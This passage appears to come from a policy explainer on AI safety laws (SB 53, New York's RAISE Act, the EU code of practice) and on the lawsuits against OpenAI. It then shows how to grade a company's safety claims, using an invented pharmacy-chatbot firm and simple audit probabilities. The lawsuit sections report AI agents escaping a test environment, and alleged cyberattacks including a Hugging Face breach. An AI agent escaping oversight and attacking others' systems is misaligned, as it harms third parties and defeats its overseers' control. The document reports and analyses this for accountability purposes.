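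The theory behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). AI companies know the most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. The Carnegie researchers add that these disclosures will give legislators better evidence for later laws, and they don't think lawmakers should stop at SB 53. They disclose that some contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California agency that receives incident reports.

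Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that California's SB 53 provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions (*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025)). Large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the companies write those summaries themselves, and California has no equivalent of the car regulator that buys vehicles from dealers and has them tested.

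Another gap in California's SB 53 is that its disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the Hugging Face breach, according to a Politico report summarised in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Several of the incidents that companies must report involve death or injury, and the breach caused neither. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them. OpenAI's proposed definition of an incident would include conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information.

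John Bailey defends the general approach in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The breach partly supports him, since a detailed rule written in 2025 might well have missed it. But SB 53's list of incidents was itself a detailed rule, and it missed the breach.

### New York and the EU

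Other governments have chosen the same starting point. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should be required to implement and publish safety frameworks, with laws or bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and the legislature did so in early 2026.

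The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The AI Act itself imposes binding duties on developers of the most powerful models, and following the code is a way to show compliance with them. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
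|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the framework? | The developer | The developer | The developer, to fairly detailed specifications |
| Who gets to read it? | Everyone | Everyone | The EU's AI Office, and the public in summary if needed |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

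The EU code does more to discourage vague frameworks. A company that signs the safety chapter must define measurable levels of risk in terms of what its models can do, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached yet. "We will act if risks become serious" would fail that requirement. The code also often requires outside evaluators, but a company can go without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if it can't find anyone qualified.

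The AI Office receives the full framework and a report on each model before its release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of turnover, which is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. Customers may learn less than they would in California, because the company needs to publish only summaries, and only as far as this helps to assess or reduce the risks. Customers therefore depend on the AI Office to read the full documents critically, and it is too early to judge whether it does.

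New York's version is closest to California's and shares its main weakness, which is that the developer still decides how precise to be. Its shorter deadline and its dedicated office in the state's financial regulator could make a practical difference. An office with its own staff can compare frameworks and ask companies what they mean by "regularly" before anything goes wrong.

### The open cases against AI developers

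By late November 2026, US authorities and private groups had begun several proceedings about the safety claims of AI developers. None had produced a finding against a company:

| Proceeding | Date | Legal basis | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | 14 October 2026 | Consumer protection | Investigation, no complaint |
| Florida against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | June 2026 | State law on unfair and deceptive practices | Lawsuit filed |
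| Eight states against OpenAI | 14 October 2026 | State consumer protection laws, public nuisance | Separate lawsuits filed |
| Non-profits against five AI companies | 12 November 2026 | California's Unfair Competition Law | Lawsuit |
| California against OpenAI | 16 November 2026 | Unfair Competition Law, public nuisance | Lawsuit filed |

The FTC is at the earliest stage, gathering evidence before it decides whether to sue. It sent Anthropic and OpenAI each a civil investigative demand, which is a kind of subpoena. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the demands concern potential consumer protection violations (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026)). The other details come from a single unnamed source quoted in *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), who said that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for marketing materials and documents on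 security incidents and safeguards. The source also said that the FTC plans to make senior executives testify.

If the source is right about the marketing materials, the FTC can compare the company's claims with its internal records, as it did with Evolv. Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chairman, argued in the IntelliVision case that a seller must be able to back up every reasonable reading of its claim. The FTC may still not sue, since many of its investigations close without a complaint.

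The eight states suing OpenAI are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, according to Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). Each state filed its own complaint in its own courts, so OpenAI could win in some states and lose in others. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the states allege OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. They want penalties and an order against misleading safety claims. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that no system is perfect and that the company had introduced protections for different age groups.

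These states have also asked the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values (Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026)). Consumer law rarely provides such a remedy. A judge would find it much easier to decide whether an advertisement was misleading than whether a future model is aligned, because there is no agreed test for alignment.

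Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, and its Attorney General alleges that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. Texas has also sued, under the same deceptive trade practices law it used against Pieces. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* quotes OpenAI's reply that safety policies should apply "to the entire AI industry - not just one company".

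### California's case against OpenAI

California's suit bears most directly on safety frameworks because it concerns how OpenAI said it developed and tested its models. Its caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, not SB 53 (California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

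California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. He claims that it actually used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and failed to follow its internal policies. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that it doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

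To win on this ground, the state will have to identify what OpenAI said and show that it was likely to mislead people. OpenAI could argue that words like "robust" are puffery, or that some statements described its released products and not its research models. If OpenAI claimed "constant oversight" or something similar, that would be harder to defend, because anyone with the logs can check whether somebody was watching.

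The public nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised about safety. A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its benefit to society.

California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from any misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation. At that rate, 400 violations would match the $1 million in SB 53. Courts have counted violations broadly in the past. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

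OpenAI rejects the state's presentation of the case. Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). He said that since the breach the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaviour by agents. OpenAI did publish those reports, which counts in its favour. But steps taken after July don't show what the company had in place when it made its earlier assurances, and the law on deceptive claims mostly concerns that earlier date.

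The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the investigators. Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. A judge may have to settle this before the main dispute. Even a state with subpoena power can take months to get the records that would show whether a company followed its own policies.

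Four days before California sued, a group of non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). They are asking for a court order, not damages. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property themselves. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this condition if it had to divert staff time to respond to the practice it complains about, so the non-profits may qualify.

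### Does liability discourage disclosure?

Companies have some reason to complain that these laws punish openness. Company A in the earlier example is worse off because it published a precise promise. A prosecutor in a deception case also needs a statement to cite, and a long, candid framework supplies more of them than a page of principles. Anthropic and OpenAI each now have a separate document for regulators, and Gallagher considers Anthropic's much thinner than its voluntary policy, as one would expect if lawyers had advised promising less in the document with legal force.

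There is evidence from finance that liability can have this effect. In 1995 the US Congress gave companies more protection against shareholder lawsuits over honest forecasts that turn out wrong, as long as the company adds meaningful warnings. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson, 2001) found that more technology companies published forecasts after the change, and that they published them more often. Other changes between the two periods may have contributed, but the result suggests that companies respond to the risk of being sued over what they disclose.

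A promise that nobody can enforce isn't worth much to a customer, because a careless developer can make it as easily as a careful one, just as untrustworthy sites could get TRUSTe's seal. Enforcement makes a false promise riskier than a true one, so it may be worthwhile even if developers disclose less, provided readers can rely more on what they do disclose.

The objection also makes existing law sound stricter than it is. A company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim, not proof beyond doubt, and SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that says it intends to test every month, and honestly reports when it misses a test, has deceived nobody if the intention was real. The objection is strongest on the missed test itself, which could still breach the framework under SB 53, because the good-faith exemption covers false statements, not broken commitments.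 California could fix this by treating a lapse more leniently if the company discloses it promptly, as Anthropic did when its evaluations ran three days late in 2024.

Legislators can also reduce the advantage of vagueness directly. The EU code requires measurable levels of risk, so every signatory has to be about as precise as its competitors. Public nuisance law avoids the problem by making companies answer for what their agents do to other people's computers, a liability that a developer can't reduce by deleting a sentence from its framework.

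## Assessing a safety claim step by step

Brindlecote, an invented company, sells a chatbot that answers pharmacy customers' questions about their medicines. The version on sale is 2.6. The company claims on its website, "Our trademarked framework is ISO/IEC 42001 certified, independently tested and has prevented every serious incident." The framework is called Keel. All the Brindlecote documents below are also invented.

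The sentence makes five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Brindlecote owns a trademark in the framework's name.
- The framework has ISO/IEC 42001 certification.
- Somebody independent has tested it.
- No serious incident has happened.
- The framework is the reason.

A reader can put the same questions to each claim:

1. What exactly is the company claiming, and for which system and version?
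2. What observation would show that the claim is false?
3. Is there a dated record?
4. Who checked, who chose and paid them, what did they see, and could they publish?
5. What happens if the company breaks its own rule?
6. Has the framework ever changed a decision at a cost to its owner?

If the company can't answer the second question, there is little point in asking for documents. Otherwise, the reader should request the certificate (with its scope and the certifier's accreditation number), the test report, the framework's change log, and the incident record.

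The trademark claim takes five minutes to check. The register lists Keel under Brindlecote's name, so the claim is true, but the trademark office did not assess whether the framework works.

### The certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management systems, so nobody can certify a framework document under it. Anthropic (2025) worded this correctly when it announced accredited certification "for our AI management system". Brindlecote's wording is wrong, but a reader can still check whether an accredited certifier has audited the company's AI management system.

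Certificate number 450027, which the certification company LL-C (2026) issued to the Danish company Auditdata, is an example of what to look for. It lists the date of the last site audit (2 April 2026), the deadline for the first follow-up audit (9 April 2027), the expiry date (8 April 2029) and a verification code. It also states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services".

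The scope needs the closest reading. Auditdata's scope covers the use of AI to support software development and the operation and improvement of products, and in consulting and internal processes. It refers to a dated Statement of Applicability, which lists the standard's controls that the company applies and its reasons for leaving any out. Read literally, the scope describes how Auditdata uses AI in its own work, so someone buying a product with an AI feature would need to ask whether that feature is included.

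Larger companies' certificates have limits too. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate in November 2024 that covered four named services, so a customer using any other service would have to check whether AWS had added it since. ServiceNow, a software company, says in a footnote that its certificate covers only the management system behind its ServiceNow AI products.

The accreditation number should lead to a body that has accredited the certifier specifically for ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS in Britain, ANAB in the United States and RvA in the Netherlands, for example, have all accredited BSI for this standard (BSI, 2026). Certifiers that audit AI management systems also have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

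ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* says that ISO itself doesn't certify anyone and refers readers to IAF CertSearch, a global database where anyone can look up a certificate by its number or the organisation's name. A missing entry doesn't prove that a certificate is fake. *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*, from the German accreditation body DAkkS, tells certifiers that they need not use the database and that publishing data there may break accreditation law. A reader who finds no entry should ask the certifier directly.

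Brindlecote's certificate is accredited and in date, and its scope includes development of the pharmacy chatbot.

### The test report

According to Brindlecote's report, a laboratory with the same access as a customer tested version 2.4 of the chatbot in March 2026. The laboratory asked the chatbot 100 questions about doses, and it answered 83 correctly. Brindlecote chose and paid the laboratory, and the contract let Brindlecote decide whether to publish. Nobody outside the company has tested version 2.6.

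A score of 83 is also less precise than it looks. The Canadian government's guide, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, uses the same score as an example. If the evaluator repeated the test with similar questions, the score could plausibly fall between 74% and 89% (a 95% confidence interval), so a competitor's chatbot that scored 87 might be no better.

The laboratory's terms matter as much as its result. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, publishes the terms it works under, and a buyer could turn them into questions for any supplier:

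- SecureBio discloses whether it received funding, and never accepts funding that depends on the results.
- It requests versions of the model without safety filters.
- Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings.
- If it redacts something, it states whether this materially affects its conclusions.

These terms build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association to which SecureBio belongs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) likewise calls for guarantees that developers can't block publication, and recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. Brindlecote's contract had no such guarantee, so if the laboratory had found something alarming, customers might never have heard of it.

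Even a test run under the best conditions can't show that a system is safe. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers the science too new for independent evaluations to serve as certification.

### Checklists for reading evaluations

Several groups have published checklists for evaluation reports. The most detailed is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to one test. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each applicable criterion.

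STREAM asks developers to state which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In one of the standard's example answers, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, counts as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill in solving laboratory problems. A higher score calls for more testing. Developers must also explain what would falsify their overall conclusions. McCaslin and colleagues warn that STREAM grades only the reporting, so a clear report of a bad test can score well.

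Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and none met the other seven, which include stating what would falsify the conclusions. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies for objections before finalising them.

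A safety result can depend on which form of a test the developer used. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1, which suggests no progress in a potentially dangerous skill. But OpenAI had used a form of the test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio later ran a harder form, in which the model must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. SecureBio recommended the harder form only after OpenAI's report came out, so this wasn't concealment, but a reader who saw only the first result would have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

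*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of a test, including who carried it out, what access they had, and who chose and paid them. It grades 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on each topic. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the testers evaluated but only 0.15 on how they were selected and paid, which 17 of the 20 gave no information about.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automatically collects published scores for 5,816 models. The paper found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting that another team would need to repeat the test.

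| Checklist | Meant for | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Reports of chemical and biological tests | Thresholds chosen in advance, human scores for comparison | Whether the test was good or the model is safe |
| Audit Cards | Evaluations of AI models generally | How the testers were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work | Whether the testers did their work well |
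| Evaluation Cards | Published benchmark scores | Whether anyone else has reported the score | Unpublished tests |
| ISED's guide | Evaluations generally | The purpose of the test and the use it is meant to inform | A scale for grading reports |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Outside testers | Limits on the developer's control over findings | Whether the developer acts on them |

Other guides are narrower. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, explains how to run automated tests but not how to interpret the results. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes a checklist, VERSIO-AI, for studies that test a named, off-the-shelf model. All these checklists deal with evaluations, so a reader still has to ask what the company does when it breaks its own framework, and whether following the framework has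 ever required it to give anything up.

### The change log and the incident record

Until July 2026, Keel required an outside test of "every release". Brindlecote then changed this to "every major release", which is why version 2.6 had no outside test. Brindlecote's blog post about the revision mentioned only "clearer language".

Real developers also leave changes out of their announcements. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks and compared each change with the company's own account of the revision. The accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if a vague mention of the general topic counts as identifying a change. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies left these out more often than changes that strengthened one (70% against 52%). The exact percentages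 are uncertain because a language model did the first round of coding and no second person independently checked the results.

A buyer should ask for a redline, which is a copy of the framework with every change marked. Anthropic has published one for each revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2. If a company has none, a buyer who saved the old version can compare it with the new one in a word processor.

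Checking the incident record requires a definition of "serious" that the company wrote before the incidents happened. Keel defines a serious incident as one that sends a user to hospital. One entry in Brindlecote's own record contradicts the claim. It records that in June 2026 the chatbot told a customer that two medicines were safe to take together, and that the customer spent a night in hospital.

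An empty record would have been weaker evidence than it seems, because it could mean that nobody was looking. The buyer should ask how many complaints staff reviewed and whether the record includes near misses. An empty record could also be luck. If chatbots like this one cause a serious incident once every five years on average, a company with no safety measures would still have about a 67% chance of going two years without one.

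Brindlecote's release log contains better evidence. In February 2026, version 2.4 failed an internal test on doses, and staff held it back for three weeks under Keel's release rule. Brindlecote lost a contract with a pharmacy chain because of the delay. This shows that staff followed the rule when it was expensive, although nobody knows whether the unrepaired version would have hurt anyone. Keel is weaker on breaches, which managers only have to "review". The certifier could suspend the certificate over a breach, but only if its auditors noticed it.

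### Four grades

Each claim gets one of four grades:

- **Shown:** dated evidence covers the claim as worded, and an outsider can check it.
- **Partly shown:** the evidence supports a narrower claim, or an older version of the system.
- **Not shown:** there is too little evidence to decide.
- **Contradicted:** good evidence conflicts with the claim.

| Claim | What would show it false | Best record | Who checked | Grade |
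|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brindlecote owns the trademark | No entry in the register | Register entry | The trademark office | Shown |
| The framework has ISO/IEC 42001 certification | The certifier never issued the certificate, or its scope excludes the chatbot | Accredited certificate for the management system | A certifier that Brindlecote chose and paid | Partly shown |
| Somebody independent has tested it | No report, or a tester with a stake in the result | Report on version 2.4, March 2026 | A laboratory that Brindlecote chose and paid | Partly shown |
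| No serious incident has happened | One serious incident | Entry for June 2026 | Brindlecote | Contradicted |
| The framework prevented incidents | Similar companies without it do just as well | A release delayed in February 2026 | Nobody outside | Not shown |

Averaging the grades would be a mistake, because a registered trademark doesn't make up for a customer in hospital.

Brindlecote could have made a claim that its evidence supports: "Our AI management system has ISO/IEC 42001 certification, an outside laboratory found that version 2.4 answered 83 of 100 dose questions correctly, and our release rule delayed that version by three weeks." This claim is less impressive, but a customer could check every part of it, and Brindlecote would have the evidence that advertising law requires.

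### Why "not shown" doesn't mean "false"

A company may do careful work and have no proof of it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats gaps in developers' safety documents as information about what an outsider can audit, not about the developers' intentions.

Many of the gaps are due to a lack of money. The cheapest frontier audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost at least $300,000. A small company's chatbot should be cheaper to examine, but even a tenth of that could be too much for a five-person firm. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that independent assessments of general-purpose AI still have no suitable source of funding and that philanthropy is too unpredictable to provide it.

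A missing document counts more against a company if the company could easily have produced it. Anyone who holds a certificate can email a copy, so a supplier that claims to be certified but won't send one deserves suspicion. If a small firm has no audit and never claimed to have one, the lack of an audit gives the buyer almost no information.

Small organisations can produce some evidence with few resources. A consultant or start-up can keep a dated change log and an incident record, and publish its test questions with the results and the version number. A customer can then repeat twenty of the questions in an afternoon. That might be enough to move a modest claim from "not shown" to "partly shown".

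But a small budget doesn't justify a higher grade. ISED recommends that the amount of disclosure depend on the system's risk and potential impact, and wrong advice about medicines is as dangerous from a small company as from a large one. A buyer can believe a start-up is honest and still decide that its pharmacy chatbot needs an outside test before patients use it.

### How much should the evidence change a buyer's mind?

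Edelman's condition for website seals also applies to badges and audits of AI companies. A worked example shows how much difference each kind of evidence makes. In a group of 200 imaginary companies, 100 are sound, so a buyer who picks one at random without seeing any evidence has a 50% chance of picking a sound one.

Suppose 80 of the sound companies and 70 of the unsound ones hold a badge. The chance that a company with the badge is sound is:

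80 / (80 + 70) = 53%

The same calculation works for an audit:

| Evidence | Sound companies that have it | Unsound companies that have it | Chance of soundness with it | Chance of soundness without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badge | 80 | 70 | 80/150 = 53% | 20/50 = 40% |
| Strict audit | 90 | 20 | 90/110 = 82% | 10/90 = 11% |
| Lenient audit | 90 | 70 | 90/160 = 56% | 10/40 = 25% |

Sound companies pass both audits equally often. The strict audit is far more informative because it fails most of the unsound ones, so it is useful for a buyer to ask a certifier how many applicants it turns away and why. The last column applies only if every company took the audit. If sound and unsound companies are equally likely to skip it, a company that never took it still has a 50% chance of being sound.

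Real audits can be even more lenient than the one in the table. Smoke readings from Gujarat's old arrangement imply that roughly 88% of the plants over the limit passed, even if every plant that failed was actually over the limit.

The share of companies that are sound to begin with also matters. If only 20 of the 200 companies were sound, 18 of them would pass the strict audit along with 36 unsound ones, so a company that passed would have a one-in-three chance of being sound.

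Odds make it easier to combine several pieces of evidence. The strict audit multiplies the odds that a company is sound by 90/20 = 4.5, and the badge multiplies them by 80/70 = 1.14. If the odds start even, a company with both has odds of about 5.1 to 1, or an 84% probability of being sound.

This works only if the badge seller and the auditor each examined the company independently. If the seller gives the badge to any company that has passed the audit, the badge adds no evidence and the figure stays at 82%. Suppose a brochure shows the audit certificate, a badge based on the certificate and an industry award based on the badge. A buyer who counted all three as separate audits would calculate odds of 4.5 × 4.5 × 4.5, or about 91 to 1, and would be 99% sure that the company was sound. The right figure is still 82%, because only the auditor examined the company.

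Published test scores carry the same risk. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection. Ten articles quoting such a score are still one piece of evidence. When more than one organisation had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases.
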